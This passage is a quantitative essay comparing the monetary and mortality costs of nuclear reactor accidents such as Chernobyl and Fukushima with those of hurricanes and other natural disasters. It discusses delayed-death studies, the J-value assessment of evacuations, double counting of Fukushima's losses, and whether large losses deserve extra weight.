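These figures are higher than many in the economic literature. *Economics Nuclear accidents and Resilient societies* cites a 2013 survey that put the cost of accidents at €0.3 to €3 per megawatt-hour, and calls the effect on the price of nuclear power negligible. Its example assumes one large release per 100,000 reactor-years, which is an engineering estimate. The observed rate is about one per 10,000, so using the accident record instead would by itself change the answer by a factor of ten.

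The illustration also contains an error. It multiplies that frequency by €1 billion of damage and gets €1 per megawatt-hour. But €1 billion divided by 100,000 is €10,000 per reactor-year, and a large reactor produces up to about ten million megawatt-hours a year, so the result should be about a tenth of a cent per megawatt-hour. To reach €1, the damage would have to be €1,000 billion, more than almost any estimate for a real accident.

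After Fukushima, a panel set up by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission estimated a much wider range of ¥0.006 to ¥1.60 per kilowatt-hour, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan, France consider nuclear power costs*. That was about $0.08 to $20 per megawatt-hour at the exchange rate of the time, with the top of the range more than 250 times the bottom. All three figures from the accident record fall within this range, towards the upper end.

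The estimates of hurricane damage, $22 billion to $67 billion a year, equal 0.07% to 0.22% of US GDP, which is about $30 trillion. That share measures the burden on the whole country, most of which hurricanes never reach. Loss per dollar of property on the exposed coast is a much better measure of the risk to a house in Miami.

The closest nuclear equivalent is the expected yearly loss as a share of what a reactor costs to build. If a large new reactor costs $10 billion, a loss of $35 million a year is 0.35% of its value. Hurricanes would destroy the same share of exposed property if that property were worth $10 trillion. If it is worth more, a dollar of exposed property has a lower expected loss than a dollar invested in a reactor, although hurricanes cost the country far more in total. The comparison is loose, because much of the nuclear loss falls on people who don't own any part of the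 plant. But it shows why we can't use the ranking of totals to decide whether to build another reactor or another house on the coast.

### The worst accidents against the worst disasters

The Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami of 2011, the costliest natural disaster in the loss tables, cost about $300 billion, and Hurricane Katrina cost about $206 billion. By the middle estimates, Chernobyl cost more than either, at $358 billion, while Fukushima falls between them at $230 billion. Both natural disasters cost more than either nuclear accident by the low estimates, but less by the high ones.

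The figures for natural disasters are also uncertain, but less so than those for nuclear accidents. Weinkle and colleagues' estimate for Katrina comes to about $150 billion, roughly a quarter below the figure on the billion-dollar list, while the highest estimate for Chernobyl is more than 20 times the lowest.

Since 1980, Tōhoku, Katrina and the 1995 Kobe earthquake are the only storms or earthquakes in the loss tables that have cost more than $200 billion. Two nuclear accidents also exceed that amount with the middle estimates, but none do with the low estimates. Five events can't establish a ratio, but three to two is far from the 1975 study's ratio of 1,000 to one. The exceedance curves for the two hazards seem to lie much closer together at the top than the averages suggest. Natural disasters have a far higher average mainly because they also cause many losses of $1 billion to $100 billion.

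Those smaller losses can add up to more than the cost of Chernobyl in a single year. Swiss Re Institute's models give about a 10% chance that natural disasters in 2026 would cost insurers alone around $320 billion, more than the middle estimate for Fukushima. An insurer can spread such losses over many countries and kinds of disaster, while the cost of a nuclear accident falls mostly on one company and one government.

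### Which results survive pessimistic assumptions?

A severe test combines the high cost estimates for Chernobyl and Fukushima with the highest accident rate that the record allows. The upper end of the 90% interval for large releases is 3.1 per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one every eight years for 417 reactors. If large releases cost an average of just over $700 billion each, total nuclear losses, including smaller accidents, would be about $94 billion a year. The real figure would be that high only if both the costs and the accident rate were this high.

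Even then, natural disasters would cost nearly three times as much, so they have the higher world total under any reasonable reading of the recorded losses. The ranking would reverse only if large releases were that frequent and also cost an average of about $2 trillion each, several times the middle estimate for Chernobyl. Counting Fukushima as part of the Tōhoku disaster wouldn't change the ranking either, because it would lower the nuclear average from $14 billion to about $10 billion a year.

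The margin over nuclear accidents is smaller for hurricanes alone. The same test gives about $21 billion a year for the 94 American reactors, just below the lowest estimate for American hurricanes, $22 billion. Hurricanes therefore probably cost the United States more, about ten times more if middle estimates are used for both. Worldwide, the test gives $94 billion a year for reactors, about the same as the rough figure for tropical cyclones, so cyclones very likely cost more, but this isn't certain.

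The comparison between nuclear accidents worldwide and hurricanes in the United States alone is less certain. Hurricanes cost more under the middle estimates, at $35 billion a year against $14 billion, but the high nuclear estimate of $32 billion exceeds the lowest hurricane estimate. The ranking of the worst single events is even less certain, because a different estimate for Chernobyl is enough to reverse it.

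## What do the money totals leave out or count differently?

The money totals for both reactor accidents and natural disasters leave out most deaths. With delayed deaths included, reactor accidents kill roughly 370 people a year worldwide. Hurricanes and tropical storms probably kill more than that in the United States alone, and by one estimate more than 55,000 a year. The money totals also depend on what counts as damage. About two-thirds of Fukushima's official cost is money spent on or set aside for compensation and decontamination, and both depend partly on how much radiation the government was willing to accept.

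### Deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl explosion and the radiation sickness that followed killed about 30 plant workers and firefighters within a few months. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, and doctors cured most of them. These cases stand out because thyroid cancer is rare in children, but most of Chernobyl's other cancers don't, so scientists have to calculate how many there will be.

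The Chernobyl Forum's estimate of up to 4,000 deaths covers only about 600,000 of the most exposed people. In 2006 the International Agency for Research on Cancer projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. A critical report that year, commissioned by a Green member of the European Parliament, projected 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide. The totals differ mainly because they cover different numbers of lightly exposed people.

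All these projections assume that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Regulators usually put the lifetime risk of a fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert (100 rem). If 10 million people each receive 0.005 sieverts, about two years of natural background radiation, the expected number of deaths is 10 million × 0.005 × 5%, or 2,500. If doses that small did no harm, the expected number would be zero.

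Health records can't easily show which answer is right, because about two million of those people would die of cancer anyway, and 2,500 more deaths would be an increase of about 0.1%. Studies of atomic bomb survivors show a clear rise in cancer above about 0.1 sieverts, and large studies of nuclear workers suggest that some risk continues below that. It is therefore reasonable to assume that harm is proportional to dose, but nobody has observed most of the deaths this assumption predicts.

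At Fukushima, radiation killed nobody in the short term, though the Japanese government has attributed one worker's later death from lung cancer to radiation exposure. Evacuating was much more dangerous. Fukushima prefecture has recognised more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths" from causes such as exhaustion and interrupted medical care.

Some of these people had fled the earthquake and tsunami rather than the radiation. Miyagi and Iwate, the prefectures farther up the coast, give a rough idea of how many. They had about 1,400 disaster-related deaths, or one for every ten people the disaster killed directly. In Fukushima prefecture, the disaster directly killed about 1,600 people, so the same ratio would give about 160 related deaths. The nuclear evacuation therefore probably caused more than 2,100 of the prefecture's related deaths. Generation Atomic's *For The First Time, World Learns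 Truth About Risk Of Nuclear* (2020), from a group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives a lower figure of 1,121, but that figure includes only deaths from exhaustion in the first three years.

### Counting the dead after Hurricane Maria

Hurricanes cause delayed deaths too. After Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the government reported 64 deaths. It later accepted an estimate of 2,975 from a study it had commissioned.

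*Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compares death certificates from mid-September 2017 to the end of March 2018 with those from the same months a year earlier. Deaths rose by 1,650, from 16,860 to 18,510, with increases in deaths from heart disease, diabetes and sepsis. This understates the toll because many people had left the island. Applying the previous year's death rate to the smaller population raises the excess to about 2,200. The paper also cites a review that allowed for displacement and estimated 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths.

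A Harvard study put the toll at nearly 5,000 in three months, according to Carrier Management (2024). The 3,299 households surveyed reported only 18 deaths from before the storm. *Detailed Discussion*, a critique of the survey, calls a number that low almost statistically impossible. If families left out earlier deaths, the rise after the storm would look too large. The Harvard researchers acknowledged that their pre-storm death rate was below the historical rate. The estimates from death certificates look more reliable, and even the lowest is about 26 times the first official count.

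### Do storms go on killing for 14 years?

Young and Hsiang (2024), in *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, examined a much longer period after each storm. They studied all 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that affected the coast of the mainland United States between 1930 and 2015. For each storm, they reconstructed the winds, averaged them over the area of each state, and looked for changes in the state's monthly death rate over the next 20 years.

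Another storm often hits a state before the effects of the last one have faded. To separate the overlapping effects, Young and Hsiang assumed that every storm changes the death rate in the same pattern over time, scaled to its wind speed. They also adjusted for permanent differences between states, normal seasonal patterns, temperature, long-term trends and national events such as flu epidemics.

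Death rates stayed above normal for about 14 years after a storm. Each metre per second of average wind led to 5.4 extra deaths per 100,000 people over that time. The typical storm averaged 6.9 metres per second across a state, which gives 37 extra deaths per 100,000. In a state of ten million people, that would be 3,700 deaths, or about 260 a year. Across all affected states, Young and Hsiang estimate that the average storm caused 7,170 to 11,430 deaths, compared with 24 in official counts. They put the yearly total at 55,280 to 88,080, or 3.2% to 5.1% of all deaths in the mainland United States.

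The researchers say they first thought the result was a calculation error. To test the method, they reshuffled the storms among dates and states in four ways, and it correctly showed no effect from these fake histories. But the range of 7,170 to 11,430 reflects only the choice of model. The standard error on the 5.4 deaths is 1.8, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 35% to 165% of the central estimate.

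In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee disputed the assumption that storms strike at random, since Texas in June is not comparable with North Carolina in August. The final model largely addresses this by comparing each state with itself and removing its seasonal pattern. The referee also worried about statewide averages, because people on the coast differ from people inland and face different winds. The referee asked for a check with county data, but Young and Hsiang reply in the paper that more detailed records do not go back far enough to study effects over 20 years.

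Another referee pointed out that the largest increase was in "other" causes of death, which include diabetes and suicide. This makes it hard to tell how a storm could have led to the deaths. Young and Hsiang suggest lost income, family members moving away, cuts in public health spending, pollution and stress, but they haven't tested any of these. The referee still thought the total was probably too low, because people who leave a state after a storm are no longer counted in that state's figures.

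Other studies give partial support. *Long-term impacts of hurricanes on mortality among Medicare beneficiaries* (Keenan, Soroka and colleagues, 2025) followed older people who stayed in the same neighbourhood after Hurricane Sandy. Over five years, death rates were 9% higher in flooded areas than in similar areas nearby. The difference was 19% in Connecticut and 8% in New York City, but close to zero in New Jersey, which had more than half of the flooded areas. If flooding itself raised death rates for years, they should have been higher in New Jersey's flooded areas too.

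*Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* covers only the month of each storm and the month after. It finds about 18,700 excess deaths between 1988 and 2019, or 580 a year, in the counties and years with a clear increase. This roughly agrees with Young and Hsiang's results for the first two months, which are about 550 to 880 deaths a year. Those two months account for only about 1% of Young and Hsiang's total. The other 99% is much less certain because it depends on detecting an average increase of 13 deaths per state per month, long after the storm.

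### Delayed deaths on both sides

Coppola and Hall added the delayed reactor deaths missing from the 1975 charts. They considered delayed deaths from other hazards negligible because official statistics attributed fewer than 1% of accidental deaths to late effects. But those statistics include a late death only if someone connects it to the accident, and a doctor who certifies a fatal heart attack three years after a hurricane has no reason to mention the storm.

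The next table treats both hazards the same way. For the nuclear figures, the 16,000 projected deaths from Chernobyl and about 2,100 deaths from the Fukushima evacuation are divided by 20,163 reactor-years, then scaled to 417 reactors.

| Average deaths per year | Immediate | With delayed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents, worldwide | 0.6 | about 370 |
| Hurricanes and tropical storms, mainland US, first two months | 140 | about 580 |
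| Hurricanes and tropical storms, mainland US, about 14 years | 140 | 55,280 to 88,080 |

Including delayed deaths multiplies the nuclear toll by about 600. By Young and Hsiang's calculation, it multiplies the storm toll by about 300 to 480. The 1975 charts therefore left out nearly all the deaths from reactor accidents, and may have left out nearly all the deaths from hurricanes too.

American storms kill more people than the world's reactors, even if we count only deaths in the first two months after each storm. Only a much higher estimate for Chernobyl would change that ranking. If Chernobyl caused 60,000 deaths, the nuclear toll would be about 1,300 a year, which is more than the two-month storm toll but still far below Young and Hsiang's total.

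The accident database counts each death as $6 million, or about $8.3 million in 2025 dollars. At that value, 370 deaths a year would add somewhat less than $3 billion to the average nuclear loss of $14 billion, because the database already includes some of those deaths. The 580 storm deaths would add about $5 billion to the middle estimate of $35 billion for American hurricanes. Young and Hsiang's death estimates would add between $460 billion and $730 billion, so deaths would make up almost all of the hurricane damage.

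Years of life lost might be a fairer measure. People who die of radiation-induced cancer lose about 20 years of life on average, according to the University of Bristol's *Evacuating a nuclear disaster area is (usually) a waste of time*. The average loss from a storm death may be no smaller, since Young and Hsiang estimate that 46% of storm deaths are among people under 45.

### Is the response part of the damage?

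After a reactor accident, a government decides who has to leave, how clean the land must be before they return, and whether undamaged reactors elsewhere keep running. These decisions can cost more than the wrecked plant. But not all of Fukushima's compensation and decontamination costs came from policy choices, because some land was too contaminated to live on. Counting only the ¥8 trillion for decommissioning would therefore understate the damage.

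Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at Bristol, pioneered a method called the J-value for judging how much relocation was worthwhile. It treats quality of life as a combination of income and life expectancy. Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, explain that a safety measure reaches its maximum reasonable cost when the lost income exactly cancels the benefit of living longer. J is the actual cost divided by that maximum, so a measure with a J above 1 is too expensive. If relocating a family costs $200,000 and the maximum is $50,000, J is 4.

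*J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) found that relocation was justified for 26% to 62% of the 115,000 people who left the Chernobyl area in 1986, and for none of the 220,000 whom the authorities moved after 1990. Together, that is only 9% to 22% of the people relocated after Chernobyl. The paper also found that none of the long-term relocation of 160,000 people after Fukushima was justified.

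The University of Bristol's summary gives the threshold at Chernobyl as about nine months of life expectancy. If people had stayed near Fukushima, they would have lost about three months on average, less than the 4.5 months the average Londoner loses to air pollution.

The economist Michael Spackman, who reviewed the J-value for Britain's safety regulator, objects in *Review of the J-value literature* that it makes very strong assumptions about how people trade money against risk. He prefers the established methods, which infer the value of a prevented death from surveys or from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. The economists Jones-Lee and Chilton argue that the J-value can't distinguish a small risk to a 40-year-old now from a risk at age 80 if both reduce life expectancy by the same amount. Thomas and Waddington reply that their critics ignore the cost of removing each risk, and that Britain's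 official value of a prevented death comes from a 1997 survey of just 167 people.

The finding that relocation after Fukushima cost more than it was worth doesn't seem to depend on who is right. If people would have lost three months of life on average had they stayed, and each cancer death takes 20 years, then one person in 80 would have died. At $8.3 million per death, avoiding that risk was worth about $100,000 per person. By 2022, Japan had spent ¥7.1 trillion on people affected by the accident, or about $400,000 for each of the 160,000 who moved. Relocation itself cost less than that, because some of the money went to businesses and to people who never left. But it would have to have cost only about a quarter as much to break even, even before counting the deaths among evacuees.

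This is an argument against keeping people away for years. It has little bearing on evacuating in the first days, when nobody knew how much radioactivity would escape. Leaving can also be right in a few badly contaminated districts even when it is wrong on average.

The cost of shutting down undamaged reactors is harder to classify. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its reactors sooner than it had planned, which cost an extra €100 billion according to an estimate cited by Bizet and Lévêque. Japan's reactors also stopped, and its trade ministry put the extra cost of imported fuel at about ¥3.6 trillion for 2013 alone. The official Fukushima total includes neither cost. Adding the German cost alone would raise the database's figure for the accident by more than half.

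Whether to include such costs depends on the purpose of the estimate. A forecast of what the next accident will cost should include the cost of whatever governments are likely to do, wise or not. Bizet and Lévêque warn that ignoring public fear is expensive too, since protests and lost elections can force a government to abandon plants it has already paid for. People deciding how strict clean-up rules should be need to know what the best response would cost, because better rules could avoid any cost beyond that.

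Hurricane losses also result partly from policy, because governments allow building on exposed coasts and sometimes subsidise the insurance. If an analyst subtracts the cost of excessive evacuation from the nuclear total, the hurricane total should also exclude damage to houses that should not have been built on those coasts.

### One earthquake, two sets of losses

Leay (2016), in *Radiation and risk*, puts the deaths from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami at nearly 20,000. Deaths from the nuclear evacuation are about a tenth of the combined toll, so blaming the nuclear accident for all 20,000 deaths overstates its toll about tenfold.

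The nuclear accident's share of the money is much larger. In 2025 dollars, the earthquake and tsunami cost about $300 billion and the accident $174 billion to $230 billion, or roughly two-fifths of the combined loss. In yen, the accident cost more than the earthquake and tsunami. Japan's government estimated in 2011 that the earthquake and tsunami had caused ¥16.9 trillion in damage, and in 2023 it put the cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion. Japanese prices rose by only about a tenth between those years, so inflation doesn't explain the difference.

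The order changes between dollars and yen because a dollar bought about 80 yen in 2011 and about 142 in December 2023. The tsunami damage looks large in dollars because analysts converted it when the yen was strong. The yen figures better reflect what Japan lost, although the nuclear total covers more kinds of loss than the tsunami total does, including lost earnings.

Adding a nuclear total to a disaster total that already includes the accident counts the accident twice. With the middle estimates, the combined loss is $530 billion, but it would come to $760 billion if both records included the accident. A single house can also be counted twice if the tsunami destroyed it, the government then closed the district, and both the disaster statistics and the compensation scheme list it.

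The Fukushima accident can count as either nuclear or tsunami damage, depending on the question. An estimate of what reactors cost should include the whole accident, because without the reactors the tsunami would still have come but Japan would have avoided the meltdowns. An estimate of what a tsunami would cost a coast that already has reactors should include it too. Adding the two estimates would count the accident twice.

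### Reactors are optional

Unlike hurricanes, reactors are a choice, but a country that doesn't build one needs electricity from another source. The average reactor produced about 6.5 million megawatt-hours in 2025, worth around $320 million at $50 per megawatt-hour, while its expected accident loss is $35 million a year. The benefit is less than $320 million because it is only the saving over the next best source. If another source is just as cheap, clean and reliable, there may be no benefit.

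The relevant comparison is therefore with other power stations. Coppola and Hall give estimates for 1975 of the yearly deaths from producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity: 15 to 120 for coal, 2 to 100 for oil, 0.13 for gas, and 0.7 to 1.6 for nuclear power. The nuclear figure leaves out reactor meltdowns and consists mostly of deaths from mining, industrial and transport accidents. Based on the record since then, meltdowns would add about 0.9 deaths per reactor-year. Nuclear power would still be far safer than coal, but not safer than gas.

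Gas looks worse in later research. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from power stations in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and about three per terawatt-hour from gas. About 18,000 deaths from reactor accidents over 94,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity works out to about 0.2 per terawatt-hour. Most estimates for wind and solar power are also well below one, so a country choosing between reactors and wind or solar will probably decide on cost and reliability.

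Other power sources have also had disasters. Coppola and Hall cite estimates that the London smog of December 1952 killed 4,000 to 8,000 people. Cold, still air trapped coal smoke over the city, though much of the smoke came from household fires rather than power stations. They also note that most of the risk from hydroelectric power comes from dam failures.

The hurricane comparison is still useful to a government that must prepare for both hazards. It shows roughly how much money to keep in reserve, and whether a reactor accident would be beyond anything the country has dealt with. For spending on safety, however, the totals matter less than what the next dollar would achieve. Coppola and Hall quote costs per life saved that range from $500 for compulsory seat belts to $7.68 million for straightening and levelling roads, though both measures reduce road deaths.

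People also have some control over hurricane losses. Young and Hsiang found that the same wind caused about three times as many deaths in states that storms rarely hit as in other states, which suggests that experience and preparation save lives.

### Should one huge loss count for more?

A hazard that costs $1 billion every year and one with a 1% yearly chance of costing $100 billion have the same expected annual loss, but many people would rather face the first. Economists explain this by saying that each extra dollar lost hurts more than the one before, because people give up luxuries first and necessities last.

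A common way to model this is to assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. B is then 1% worse than A for a country with an income of $5 trillion a year, 11% worse for one with $500 billion, and more than twice as bad for one with $120 billion. A small country therefore has good reason to fear a large accident more than its expected cost alone would justify. For the United States or Japan, the effect on the national average is tiny.

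The average doesn't show how unevenly the loss falls. People who live near a reactor can lose everything in an accident, and because the industry's liability is limited, they depend on the government for much of their compensation. Another reason for caution, according to Bizet and Lévêque, is that people dislike unknown odds more than known ones. When experts disagree about a probability, people tend to believe the most pessimistic expert. This is reasonable if the optimistic estimates come from models that have left things out before.

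The case against giving disasters extra weight is clearest for deaths, because families of people killed in car crashes lose just as much as families of disaster victims. A regulator might have to choose between spending the same money on preventing an average of ten deaths a year in rare disasters or 20 in car crashes. Giving disaster deaths triple weight would favour the first option, and on average ten more people would die each year.

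Bizet and Lévêque add that people overestimate small probabilities and pay more attention to how dreadful an accident would be than to how likely it is. A government that followed these fears would overspend on nuclear safety and might choose coal, which kills more people. Public alarm has costs too, but an analyst can estimate them directly. NERA Economic Consulting's *Review of the J-value literature* (2009), the full version of Spackman's report, recommends looking more closely at all the costs of particular hazards, along with "societal concerns". This seems better than multiplying every large loss by an arbitrary factor, which could count the same cost twice.

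Any extra weight given to large losses would also apply to natural disasters. Suppose each loss is squared, so that one $200 billion disaster counts as much as 100 disasters of $20 billion. With the middle estimates for Chernobyl and Fukushima and only the nine costliest storms and earthquakes since 1980, natural disasters are still about 1.6 times worse per year than accidents at today's 417 reactors, compared with 19 times worse without the extra weight. Cubing the losses would make the two about equal, but one $200 billion disaster would then count as much as 1,000 disasters of $20 billion.
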